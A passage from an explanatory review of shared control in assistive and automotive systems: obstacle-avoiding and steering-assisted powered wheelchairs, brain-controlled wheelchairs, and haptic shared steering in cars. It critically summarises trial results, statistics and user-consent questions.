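The difference between 76 per cent and one mechanical failure is too large to explain easily by chance. But the distracting game and the very narrow doorway made crashes likely, and the computer had an accurate map of every door. A user's home would have open drawers, other people and furniture that gets moved.

### LUCI and REACT

LUCI is a commercial add-on for powered wheelchairs that needs neither a map nor markers. Its radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras scan for obstacles all around the chair and for drop-offs such as kerbs. The system divides the surroundings into eight zones. Ten times a second, it sets maximum forward and turning speeds for each zone, and it reduces any command that exceeds them. This safety filter changes speed but leaves direction to the user.

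A filter of this kind can leave the user stuck. If they steer at a door post, the chair slows almost to a standstill, and they have to find a way round by themselves. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, by Loke, Goh and colleagues, describes REACT, a program built on top of LUCI that changes the chair's direction as well as its speed. REACT is designed to work without predicting a goal or a route, because predictions that suit a joystick may fail with a head array or a sip-and-puff switch.

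REACT acts only when the user's commanded speed is above LUCI's limit and that limit is low. It then scores 21 headings in a 120-degree cone centred on the user's direction, favouring headings that are close to that direction and where LUCI allows a higher speed. The chair takes the heading with the best score, at the user's speed or LUCI's limit, whichever is lower.

If the user pushes the joystick 80 per cent of the way, straight at a door post, LUCI might limit the chair to 10 per cent in that direction and 70 per cent at 30 degrees to the right. With LUCI alone, the chair creeps towards the post at 10 per cent. With REACT, it could turn 30 degrees to the right and continue at 70 per cent. Loke and colleagues chose weights that favour safety over staying close to the user's direction, so the turns can be large. Users can switch REACT off, and can override LUCI with a separate button.

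Loke and colleagues tested the system in 2026 with four men who already used powered wheelchairs. Three of the five sessions were driving visits of two to three hours each. The men drove through doorways, up and down ramps, into a lift, alongside a bed and around moving obstacles, in a hospital where therapy went on around them. On each driving visit they did the set tasks with no assistance, with LUCI alone, and with LUCI and REACT together.

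One man stopped after a single driving visit because the study's wheelchair could not meet his seating needs. The table shows the other three men's results. Safety incidents were collisions, dangerous drop-offs and emergency stops by the researchers. Clinicians watched the driving and gave the skill score, which is out of 100.

| Driver | Measure | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
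| Man aged 65 with ALS, joystick | Incidents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | Skill score | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Man aged 64 with spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | Incidents | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| | Skill score | 84.0 | 88.9 | 96.0 |
| Man aged 29 with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing, joystick | Incidents | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| | Skill score | 49.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The man with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, drove well without assistance and gained almost nothing from having it. The able-bodied joystick users in the experiment by Ezeh and colleagues showed the same pattern. The man using sip-and-puff improved with LUCI and again with REACT, perhaps because small corrections are difficult with a switch that has so few directions.

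The man with cerebral palsy had by far the most incidents without assistance, and LUCI's speed limits removed most of them. He had three more incidents with REACT added than with LUCI alone, a difference small enough to be chance. He felt most comfortable and confident with REACT, but expected to use it less often in everyday life. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected turns may disorient someone who cannot see well. In the last session, he preferred a setting that redirected the chair less.

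Comfort and reported driving habits also began to change with practice, which a single short session would not have shown. The man with cerebral palsy rated his comfort with LUCI at 5 out of 7 on the first driving visit and 6 on the next two, while his rating without assistance fell from 3 to 2. The two men with the most incidents said they were beginning to change how they drove to make use of the help.

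Across the three men, incidents fell from 52 without assistance to 16 with LUCI and 12 with REACT added. Slowing the chair accounts for most of that reduction, and only the man using sip-and-puff clearly benefited from redirection. Three drivers are too few to show how common each pattern is. On the first driving visit, all three completed the conditions in order of increasing assistance, so practice may have favoured REACT. One of the researchers works for LUCI's manufacturer.

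### When the user corrects the machine

NavChair and REACT start from the user's command and correct it. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CoNav, a chair that mostly starts from the computer's route and lets the user adjust it. The user chooses a destination on a screen, and the computer plans a route and drives. If the user moves the joystick, the computer averages the path they are steering with the planned one, giving the user's path more weight the more joystick inputs they make in a given period. A second planner then tries to follow the combined path without hitting anything.

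Twenty-one unimpaired volunteers drove this chair along a corridor about 25 metres long, zigzagging between eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each went through twice under manual control, twice with the computer driving alone and twice with shared control.

| Mode | Total collisions | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 92.1 |
| Autonomous | 158 | 72.8 |
| Shared | 18 | 72.5 |

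Shared and manual control both led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving. The difference between shared and manual control was not significant (p = 0.126); if the two were equally safe, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that shared control significantly reduced collisions therefore holds only in comparison with the autonomous mode, which hit something almost four times per run. Its planner looked for the shortest route and cut too close to the whiteboards.

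The order of the modes further weakens the comparison with manual control. Everyone drove manually first and used shared control last, after four runs through the same corridor. Practice alone could explain why there were nine fewer collisions with shared control. Collisions also stopped participants just short of the end in five of the shared runs, compared with two of the manual runs.

The evidence that shared control saved effort is better. People used the joystick 14 per cent of the time under shared control, compared with 61 per cent under manual control, and finished about 20 seconds sooner. Fifteen of the 21 preferred shared control, six preferred manual control and nobody preferred the autonomous mode. Some complained of a delay between moving the joystick and feeling the chair respond, which made them push further and then overcorrect.

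### A hospital test with 30 patients

Tests with able-bodied volunteers can show that a system works, but many of its intended users steer differently. In *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation*, Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011) tested a chair with 30 in-patients at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome. Some had severe physical or cognitive disabilities, and none had experience with powered wheelchairs.

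The chair always blended the patient's command with the computer's, because too much help can make people lose abilities they still have. Each command got a score between 0 and 1 for how smooth, direct and safe it was at that moment. The computer multiplied each command by its score and by one half, then added the results. If the patient scored 0.6 and the computer 0.9, their weights were 0.3 and 0.45, so the computer had 60 per cent of the influence. These weights add up to 0.75, so by this formula the chair would move at three quarters of the requested speed even if both commands were identical.

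Urdiales and colleagues used a fairly simple obstacle-avoidance program to generate the computer's command because a better one would have scored higher than the patients nearly all the time, and the chair would then have driven itself.

All 30 patients drove through a doorway about 90 centimetres wide in both directions. But two patients with severe physical disabilities and good cognitive scores seem to have noticed the computer's corrections and fought them, which made their driving less efficient. Others made inconsistent choices but accepted the corrections, and their driving suffered less.

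The experiment showed that people with very different disabilities could use the system, but it did not compare collisions with and without shared control. It therefore cannot support the claim in a news summary, *Shared control for wheelchairs* (Hauert, 2011), that shared control avoided all collisions. A separate safeguard layer stopped the chair before collisions even when patients drove down the corridor without shared control, and all of them completed that task too. The patients tried the doorway only with shared control, because doctors expected many of them to fail without it.

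### A controlled trial with wheelchair users

Leblong and colleagues ran a trial comparing driving with and without an anti-collision module. The participants were 23 experienced users of powered wheelchairs, with conditions such as spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. They drove three circuits in Rennes, France, each three times with the module on and three times with it off, in random order. Neither the drivers nor the two therapists who counted collisions were told when the module was on, although a driver might have guessed from the way the chair moved.

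The module calculated speed limits from the distances around the chair and combined them with the user's command. The chair stopped about 15 centimetres from an obstacle if the user drove straight at it, and went round it if the user approached at an angle.

On the first two circuits, collisions were rare and the module made no significant difference. The third had a simulated lift, a moving obstacle and passages as narrow as 75 centimetres for a chair 62 centimetres wide. There, the average number of collisions per person fell from 2.0 to 0.65 with the module, a statistically significant drop. The share of people who hit anything fell from 61 to 39 per cent.

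Individual results varied around the average. With the module on, eleven people had fewer collisions on the third circuit, including one who went from eight to two and another who went from six to none. But five people had more, including one who went from one to three. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each person drove the circuit only three times in each condition. A correction in a narrow passage may also spoil a path that an experienced driver had already judged well.

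The module increased the average time on the third circuit by about 3 per cent, from 173.5 to 178.8 seconds. It did not change reported workload, satisfaction or driving skill scores.

The trial by Leblong and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that a correction system can prevent collisions among people who use powered wheelchairs, because participants drove with and without the module in random order and the assessors did not know when it was on. But the trial excluded anyone who had trouble driving safely, because the researchers wanted participants who could keep control if the prototype failed. The same group later tested the approach on people who do have difficulty driving, and Loke and colleagues cite that work among the studies in which assistance reduced collisions or improved driving.

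### Who could benefit?

Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 million adults living in the community in the United States use wheelchairs. If about a tenth of them have electric models, as figures from Leblong and colleagues suggest, roughly half a million people use electric wheelchairs. Many of them, like the man with ALS, already drive well enough that assistance would add little.

This count leaves out people who could drive a powered chair only with assistance. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, note that older adults with cognitive impairments may not be allowed powered chairs because of safety concerns. They built an add-on that uses cameras to prevent collisions and spoken prompts to help the user steer around obstacles. Without an assisted chair, these people may have to wait for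 someone to push them, so a comparison with unassisted driving is only partly relevant.

Most of the experiments were also short. Carlson and Demiris's circuit took about half a minute, CoNav's corridor little more than a minute, and the hardest circuit in Rennes about three minutes. Even the five sessions with LUCI and REACT took place in a hospital, in a chair that was not the user's own. Collisions may be much rarer at home than on a course designed to cause them, so finding out how many a system prevents could take months of ordinary driving.

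Such a trial would have to record how much people drive as well as how often they crash. In the last session of the LUCI study, two of the men chose to drive up a van ramp themselves, though their caregivers normally did it for them, and said they were confident doing it only with assistance. If they drive to more places, they could have more collisions a year, even if each journey is safer.

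## How much control should a wheelchair user keep when the input signal is weak?

REACT helped the man who drove by sip-and-puff most, probably because of the limits of his input device. A joystick lets the user set the direction and strength of a movement. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) calls this proportional control and contrasts it with discrete control, where the user can only turn a signal on or off.

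Sip-and-puff switches send discrete commands. *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces* describes a common scheme with four: a hard puff drives the chair forward, a hard sip drives it back, a soft puff turns it right, and a soft sip turns it left. The user has to produce two distinct pressures and hold them, which some people with high spinal cord injuries cannot do. With a head array, the user moves their head to press switches in the headrest.

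With either device, the user can control the angle of a turn only by choosing when to start and end it. If the chair turns at 30 degrees a second, ending the turn a third of a second late adds 10 degrees, which can be enough to hit a door frame. Ezeh's doctoral thesis, *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, reports that these devices often cause frustration, fatigue and collisions. Argall (2013) points out in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines* that someone with a physical impairment might accept less precise control in exchange for an interface that tires them less.

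### Steering with brain signals

People who cannot use any of these devices may still be able to drive with a brain–computer interface. Most brain-controlled wheelchairs use electrodes on the scalp, which pick up faint and noisy electrical activity. In one method, motor imagery, the user imagines moving their hands or feet, and a program called a decoder estimates which they are imagining. Another method flashes options on a screen and detects the P300, the brain's response to the option the user is waiting for. This method suits choosing a destination from a menu.

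According to *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, some scalp-based systems take several seconds to respond, and others rely heavily on machine intelligence to guide the chair. Not everyone can produce a usable signal. In *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018), only 10 of 15 able-bodied volunteers met the required error rate of 30 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting three turns right in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in three.

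The chair's software therefore has to supply most of the detail. It can treat a decoded "right" as the user's rough choice of direction and set the exact angle by finding a clear heading nearby, much as NavChair does with a joystick direction. If "right" stands for 45 degrees and there is an open doorway at 30 degrees, the software steers the chair toward the doorway.

The surroundings can also help the program decide whether a command was a mistake, an idea that researchers explored in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*. Suppose there is a wall on the left, so the program gives a left turn a starting probability of only 0.1. If the decoder is right 70 per cent of the time and reports "left", Bayes' rule gives

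(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21

and the chair ignores the command. This is useful if the decoder made an error. But a user who wants the light switch on that wall would have to produce three "left" signals in a row before the program rated a left turn as more likely than not. The noisier the signal, the more the program relies on its own assumptions about where people go.

### What the user learned and what the chair did

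Carlson and Millán (2013), in *Brain-Controlled Wheelchairs*, showed that four healthy people could master a wheelchair that combined motor imagery with shared control and let them give commands whenever they chose. We can't tell from this experiment whether people who need such a chair would manage as well.

In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) tested a brain-controlled wheelchair with three people who had spinal cord injuries. The youngest, aged 26, could not move below the neck and needed a ventilator. The other two, aged 59 and 56, could lift their arms and move their fingers slightly. The participants learned to turn the chair one way by imagining moving both hands and the other way by imagining moving both feet. If they gave no command, the chair went forward. A depth camera and a laser scanner detected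 obstacles, and the computer steered the chair around them.

The participants trained for two to five months, then drove through a hospital space full of ordinary furniture, passing four waypoints. The researchers had no time to repeat the drives without assistance, so they simulated the unassisted drives using each participant's decoding accuracy and command speed.

| Participant | Training | Decoding accuracy | Waypoints reached | Simulated, with assistance | Simulated, without |
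|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 | 5 months | 45% at first, 95% at the end | 95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Aged 59 | 3 months | about 68% throughout | 45.0% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Aged 56 | 2 months | 43% at first, 74% at the end | 73.3% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

In the simulation, assistance added between 15 and 35 percentage points. It helped the two people with weaker signals most, but the 26-year-old still reached more waypoints without assistance than they did with it. There was a similar gap in the real chair at the hardest waypoint, which required a well-timed turn into a corridor. The 26-year-old reached it in 80 per cent of attempts, the 56-year-old in 20 per cent and the 59-year-old never.

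Tonin and colleagues conclude that the user's learning is essential. The two people who drove better had learned to produce more distinct brain patterns and to give commands faster, while the 59-year-old had done neither. With only three people, other explanations are possible. For example, the best driver had practised on 29 days, compared with 11 for each of the others.

The speed of the signal limits how much the user can control. By the end of training, the 26-year-old's signal carried 0.27 bits a second, equivalent to one error-free choice between left and right every 4 seconds. The 59-year-old's averaged 0.10 bits a second, or one choice every 10 seconds. A chair moving at half a metre a second travels 2 metres between choices in the first case and 5 in the second, and something other than the user has to steer it over that distance.

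How much the computer steered is harder to measure. The 59-year-old gave no command for 83 per cent of the driving time, compared with 47 and 42 per cent for the other two. Tonin and colleagues count this as time under the chair's control. But giving no command was also the only way to go forward, so for some of that time the user was choosing to do so. Going forward also took effort, because a decoder's output tends to drift left or right when the user relaxes, and the user has to keep the two imagined movements in balance to go straight.

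Updating the decoder can also undo what the user has learned. The 56-year-old reached 98 per cent accuracy in the seventh session, on a newly fitted decoder. A week later accuracy fell sharply, because the on-screen steering wheel now responded differently and the participant had to relearn it. Argall similarly argues that any chair that adapts to its user should not change so fast that the user can no longer predict it.

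Brain signals may not be the best option for everyone in this group. Anthony Ritaccio, a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic, told HealthDay that Stephen Hawking could steer a wheelchair by twitching one digit. Two of the three participants could move their fingers a little, so a reliable switch under one finger might have served them better than a decoder that was wrong a quarter of the time.

Electrodes inside the skull pick up a clearer signal. In 2022, Tonin and colleagues knew of no wheelchair driven through an implant. In December 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that a man with quadriplegia had steered one outdoors in a clinical trial. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2026) calls it a smart wheelchair, so the chair may have done part of the steering. *Roscommon man helps develop thought-controlled wheelchair after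 brain implant* (Canny, 2026) describes a second user, a 43-year-old with motor neurone disease. Each account covers one user, so they show that driving this way is possible but not how often it goes wrong. If implants provide faster and more accurate commands, their users will need less help with steering than Tonin's participants did.

### Do users want the help?

Argall states that users of assistive devices "overwhelmingly prefer to cede only a minimum amount of control authority", and that their acceptance of a device should count for more than its measured performance. A device that drives well is no help if its owner refuses to use it. But one of the two sources Argall cites for this preference is a survey about artificial arms, which people wear and can do without for much of the day. Someone who cannot cross a room without a wheelchair may weigh control differently.

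Direct evidence from disabled users suggests that they want some automation but also want to keep much of the control. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) asked people with limited use of their arms how much automation they wanted in an assistive robot, from 0 (none) to 10 (full autonomy). The most common answer was 5. Most of the rest were lower, and nobody chose the highest levels, because they wanted to stay independent of technical devices. They still agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. The man with quadriplegia who tested Zhou and colleagues' robot arm at home ranked manual control first, although he was faster with assistance.

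Other users have welcomed more help, including the man with cerebral palsy who felt most comfortable with REACT. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026), an editorial, describes a study by Douglas and colleagues in which several people used brain control to direct several robots in everyday tasks. Giving the robots more autonomy significantly reduced the users' workload without making them less accurate. The lighter workload is a reason to accept help, though it does not always make users more satisfied.

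Able-bodied volunteers are a poor guide to how much control wheelchair users should keep. They use the chair for only an hour, so they do not face the fatigue of driving all day or the loss of a skill they have spent years acquiring. Xu and colleagues noticed that able-bodied volunteers who preferred manual control were more likely to have used a joystick or a wheelchair before. If that holds for disabled people, experienced drivers will tend to resist help that a new user would accept, and a short trial with novices will overestimate demand for that help.

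Few studies have asked how much help people want, rather than which kind. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) identifies two close predecessors. One, by Dragan and Srinivasa, compared timid and aggressive assistance among able-bodied students. The other followed people with spinal cord injuries for three weeks, but compared only full manual control with full autonomy. Tonin and colleagues did not formally ask participants about their experience, so there is the least evidence about what people want when the machine does most of the driving.

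### When the doubt is about judgement

A person with dementia may move a joystick perfectly well but steer into a wall, or into another resident, without noticing the danger. How and colleagues note that this person might have no powered chair at all unless the chair can intervene. A chair that intervenes only to prevent collisions still lets its user go down the corridor alone.

The objection is that the user may never have agreed to the rule. Someone who doesn't understand why the chair has stopped cannot easily object, ask for a different rule or find the button that turns this one off. The same software could also be used to keep someone indoors by stopping the chair at the front door.

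The strength of the objection depends on what the machine decides. An automatic stop rules out one movement, while automatic steering chooses the path. Some chairs plan the whole route. Argall considers this especially suitable for people with cognitive impairments, although it leaves them with the least to decide. Users can ignore the spoken prompts in How and colleagues' system.

Restricting the machine to stopping the chair also has a drawback, because some users need help with steering. How and colleagues summarize a test of CARMEN, a chair that can combine the user's direction with its own. Eighteen people aged 36 to 84, mostly older adults, with physical or cognitive disabilities, drove it round a household course. Some could not finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it shared the steering. Sharing was also generally more efficient, except for users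 with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the chair's steering.

This supports steering help, since the freedom to choose a direction was of little use to people who then got stuck. It does not settle the question of consent, because the people who resisted were those best able to notice the corrections, and the others may have accepted them or may not have noticed them. A person who cannot give informed consent can still show dislike, for example by repeatedly pushing the joystick the same way after a stop. Software cannot reliably tell this from confusion, but a relative or carer who knows the person might. Letting the person drive with the help on and off, and watching which they seem to prefer, would be better than assuming they agree.

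### Who sets the amount of help?

The simplest design only stops or slows the chair. It is easy to understand, and a joystick user who gets stuck can back up and try again in a few seconds. For someone who can make one reliable choice every 10 seconds, recovering from each blocked path takes a lot of time and effort. A weak signal is therefore a reason for the machine to steer as well as stop.

An opt-out button, such as the one that overrides LUCI, protects a user who knows about something the sensors have not detected. But the user needs a spare movement or signal to operate it. Tonin's participants had two commands, left and right, and needed both for driving. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* describes a design by Rebsamen and colleagues that deals with this problem. The user picks a destination with the slow P300 method, the chair takes them there, and a faster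 motor-imagery signal is reserved for stopping it. The user gives up steering but keeps the two most important decisions, where to go and whether to continue.

Users could also set the level of help themselves. *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* warns that switching between modes while driving is tiring and adds to the mental load. Automatic switching avoids this, but may not suit the individual. Choosing a setting once and rarely changing it is less work for users, but the setting may no longer suit them by the afternoon if they tire, or within months if they have a disease such as ALS.

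Clinicians can set limits for people who cannot judge the risk themselves. They have a reason to be cautious, because they can see when someone has a collision but not when someone forgoes a trip. A clinician could set only a maximum speed and a minimum level of protection, and let the user choose anything within those limits. The clinician would then have to justify only the limits, and could relax them as the person's driving improved.

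Software can also determine when the chair should help. Philips and colleagues gave a simulated brain-controlled chair three kinds of assistance (avoiding collisions, steering around obstacles and recovering the right orientation) and activated extra help when the driver was in difficulty. In *Learning Shared Control by Demonstration for Personalized Wheelchair Assistance*, Kucukyilmaz and Demiris (2018) gave the user and a remote assistant force-feedback joysticks linked by software springs, so that each could feel the other's movements. From one demonstration, a program learned to predict the assistant's commands using the user's commands, the chair's speed and the distances to obstacles.

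With the learned assistance, users moved the joystick more smoothly and stayed about as far from obstacles as with a human helper, but took longer to finish. All the participants were non-disabled. The method could suit people whose commands are too inconsistent for a program to learn from, including some with severe cognitive impairments. However, it copies the helper's judgement of when to step in, so if a nervous carer takes over the joystick at every doorway during training, the chair will also take over at every doorway.

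## How does a car share the steering wheel with its driver?

Kucukyilmaz and Demiris linked two people's joysticks with software springs, whereas haptic shared control in a car links the driver and a computer through a single steering wheel. A motor on the steering column pulls the wheel towards the angle the computer has chosen, and the driver can give way or resist. This resembles force reflection in remote arms, except that the torque the driver feels comes from the computer's planned path rather than from contact with an object.

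### The torques on the wheel

The wheel responds to the sum of all the torques on it. Scholtens (2018), in *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, models a steering wheel with an equation that can be written as

driver's torque + motor's torque = I × angular acceleration + B × angular speed + K × angle

The inertia I measures how hard it is to start the wheel turning, and the damping B resists fast turning. The stiffness K pulls the wheel back to straight ahead. On the road, much of this pull comes from the front tyres, which tend to line up with the direction of travel. Scholtens's model used an inertia of 0.3 kilogram square metres, a damping of 2 newton-metre seconds per radian and a stiffness of 4.2 newton-metres per radian.

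When the wheel is at rest, the inertia and damping terms are zero. Leave out K for the moment as well, and treat the driver's arms and the motor as two springs. Suppose the driver pulls towards 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) with a stiffness of 6 newton-metres per radian, and the motor pulls towards 0 with a stiffness of 2. The wheel rests at the angle θ where the two torques cancel:

6 × (0.2 − θ) = 2 × θ

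This gives a wheel angle of 0.15 radians, where the driver and the motor apply opposing torques of 0.3 newton-metres each. If the driver relaxes their arms to a stiffness of 2, the wheel moves back to 0.10 radians, halfway between the two targets.

The result is a weighted average, as in linear blending. The machine's weight α is the motor's stiffness divided by the sum of the motor's and the driver's stiffness, so it is 0.25 when the driver is tense and 0.5 when the driver is relaxed. But here the driver can change the weight at any moment by tightening opposing arm muscles together, which stiffens the arms without moving them. Abbink and colleagues note that drivers can also stay relaxed and ignore the motor, or actively give way, which amplifies its effect.

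The blending formula averages only the angles. Marcano and colleagues point out that it does not apply to the torques on a conventional steering wheel, which add together.

Averaging the driver's and the automation's steering angles can still steer the car into a pillar. If the driver pulls left to avoid it and the motor pulls equally hard to the right, the wheel stays straight until the driver pulls harder.

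### What the designer has to choose

Scholtens used a design framework by van Paassen, another Delft researcher. The framework separates four choices: the reference path, the strength of the corrections, the feedforward torque and the motor's authority.

The motor steers towards a reference path. The simplest choice is the middle of the lane, but many drivers cut bends. A designer can instead use a model of how people steer, or fit the path to one person's driving.

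The correction, or feedback torque, depends on how far the car is from this path and how far its heading is from the path's:

feedback torque = overall gain × (heading gain × heading error + position gain × position error)

Feedback acts only once there is an error. In a bend, the motor can also apply feedforward torque, which depends on the steering angle the bend requires. Suppose the wheel has a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian and the bend requires an angle of 0.3 radians, so holding the wheel there takes 0.6 newton-metres. If the designer sets the feedforward torque to half of that, the motor and the driver each supply 0.3 newton-metres. With the full amount, the car could in theory follow the bend by itself, but feedforward alone would not correct its path if a gust of wind pushed it sideways.

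The last choice is the motor's authority, or stiffness. It has to be low enough for the driver to overpower the motor, but high enough to stop wind and the slope of the road from pushing the car off its path.

The automation's authority can also change with risk. Mulder and colleagues at Delft built a lane-keeping system that predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and made the wheel stiffer as the car came closer to the edge of the lane. Drivers kept to their lane better and steered less, though some still steered against the motor at times. In a flight simulator based on the horse-riding metaphor, the pilot could reduce the automation's stiffness with a sustained firm push on the controls, which switched the system from a loose rein to a tight one.

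In *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2023) examined 20 experiments with real drivers published between 2017 and August 2022. About half of the systems adjusted how car and driver shared control according to the driver's condition or behaviour, such as drowsiness or grip strength. Just over a quarter based this on measures of danger, such as the time left before a collision.

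### Guidance that cannot detect obstacles

An early experiment tested the benefits of guidance and what happens when it is wrong. Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, asked 11 people to follow the centreline of a winding road in a simulator at a fixed 15 miles an hour. The motor steered towards a point on the centreline 10 metres ahead. It acted as a spring with a stiffness of 1.2 newton-metres per radian and never applied more than 0.82 newton-metres, a torque that an adult can easily overpower.

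The researchers also put 30 obstacles on the centreline. The automation could not detect them, so it kept steering towards them. The participants knew that avoiding the obstacles was entirely their job.

Each person drove with and without guidance under three conditions. In one, they only had to drive. In another, the screen was blank unless they pressed a key to see the road for one second. In the third, they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. The table shows how much guidance reduced the distance from the centreline, leaving out the seconds around each obstacle, and the share of obstacles that drivers hit.

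| Condition | Reduction in path error | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| One-second views | 41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Identifying tones | 38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Guidance also made driving less demanding. With it, drivers asked to see the road 29 per cent less often and identified the tones 18 milliseconds faster. The improvement in response time was small, since a car at that speed travels only about 12 centimetres in 18 milliseconds, and it disappeared near obstacles.

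The increase in collisions was statistically significant in the first two conditions but not in the third. With driving only, drivers had about nine collisions in 330 encounters with obstacles when guided, and about two without guidance. The car would have hit every obstacle if the drivers had let the motor steer, so they overruled it nearly every time. But they had been told that the system would not avoid obstacles, and the motor's torque was weak. A driver who expected the system to avoid obstacles, or who had to overcome a stronger motor, might do worse.

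### Conflict torque in bends

Drivers can also end up steering against the motor when the sensors are working properly. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, say these conflicts are one reason drivers reject this kind of automation.

In the spring example, the torque with which the driver and the motor oppose each other is

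conflict torque = (driver stiffness × motor stiffness) / (driver stiffness + motor stiffness) × difference between their target angles

If the driver's stiffness is 6 newton-metres per radian, the motor's is 2, and their intended steering angles differ by 0.2 radians, they push against each other with a torque of 0.3 newton-metres. Raising the motor's stiffness to 6 doubles this torque to 0.6. A designer can therefore reduce the conflict by weakening the motor, which also weakens its help, or by bringing the motor's path closer to the driver's.

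Scholtens tried the second approach with 16 drivers in a simulator. On the first day they drove through bends at 24 metres per second (86 kilometres an hour) without guidance, and a computer fitted a model of steering to each person's driving. About a week later they drove the same road in four ways: without guidance, with an older controller that steered towards the middle of the lane, with a new controller that followed the group's average path, and with the same new controller following the driver's own path. The order varied between drivers.

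The driver and the motor pulled in opposite directions significantly less often with either version of the new controller than with the older one. Drivers also applied less torque with both new versions than with the older controller or no guidance. Personalizing the path made no significant difference to either measure. But drivers rated only the personalized version significantly higher than both the older controller and unassisted driving for usefulness and satisfaction.

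On a satisfaction scale from −2 to 2, one driver gave the personalized version a 2 and the average version 0.2, saying that the average version seemed to intervene in peaks. Other drivers preferred the average path even when the personalized one matched their driving well.

The new controller had a lower conflict count, but it did not always steer as drivers wanted. Drivers pushed against the older controller to cut the bend more, whereas they pushed against the new one to move back towards the middle of the lane, apparently because its feedforward torque was too strong. The model assumed that drivers entered each bend from the middle of the lane, but many did not. The conflict measure also counted how often the torques opposed each other but not how strongly, and it recorded no conflict when a driver gave in to the motor.

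### Changing lanes and avoiding a crash

A lane change creates a larger conflict, because the motor resists the driver all the way to the next lane. Switching the guidance off when the driver indicates avoids this, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate. Abbink and colleagues describe a system by Tsoi and colleagues that switches its reference path to the next lane when the driver pushes hard enough and the surroundings allow it. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, which was less steep when they indicated. They could change lanes comfortably and still benefit from lane keeping.

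*A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* applies a similar idea within a lane. The computer accounts for the driver's torque when it plans the path, so a driver who wants to keep further left can shift the path instead of pushing against the motor for the whole journey.

A sudden obstacle raises the pillar problem again, because the driver and the computer may choose different sides. Della Penna and colleagues left the choice to the driver by making the wheel less stiff around the angle that would steer into the obstacle. In the most urgent cases the motor's stiffness became negative, so it pushed the wheel further from that angle whichever way the wheel began to turn. For example, if the motor's stiffness is −3 and the driver's is 2, the total is −1 and the wheel turns to one side. A driver who tenses up to a stiffness of 6 brings the total to 3 and can still hold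 the wheel straight. Once the driver chose a side, the motor helped them steer round the obstacle and back onto a safe path.

In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this system than without help and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly 3 metres in that time. However, the system has to detect the obstacle first, which the motor in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment could not have done.

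### When the guidance suddenly stops

If a tense driver is holding the wheel at 0.15 radians against the motor and the motor cuts out, the wheel turns further, to the driver's own target of 0.2 radians. If the motor cuts out when a driver is relying on it to turn into a bend, the wheel does not turn far enough.

Delft researchers tested this with 32 people in a simulator at 100 kilometres an hour. They compared driving without guidance to driving with two strengths of continuous guidance, and with two versions that acted only when the car was about to be more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. The researchers warned participants that the system might shut down, but didn't say when. It shut down 41 metres before a bend. The table shows each driver's largest distance from the middle of the lane, averaged across drivers, in that bend and in a similar earlier one where the guidance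 was working.

| Guidance | Earlier bend (metres) | Bend after shutdown (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Only beyond half a metre | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Same, but guiding back to the middle | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Strong continuous | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The strongest guidance gave the best lane keeping until it shut down. The drivers who had used it then kept their lane worst, and were the only group to stray significantly further than those who had driven without guidance. At the worst moment they were on average 3.7 seconds from crossing the edge of the lane, compared with 5.2 seconds for unassisted drivers in the same bend.

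The effect was brief, and drivers quickly regained control. They usually noticed when continuous guidance stopped. Most did not notice when the versions that acted only beyond half a metre stopped, but they had already been steering for themselves nearly all the time.

Drivers who had been pushing against continuous guidance tended to drift towards the inside of the bend when the opposing torque disappeared. With strong guidance, some drivers resisted the motor while others almost let go of the wheel, so they shared control to very different degrees under the same setting.

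These drivers had used each system for only a few minutes, on an empty road with gentle bends. The researchers fixed the car's speed, as in the studies by Griffiths and Gillespie and by Scholtens, so they could not test whether drivers use the help to go faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) studied that question in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*

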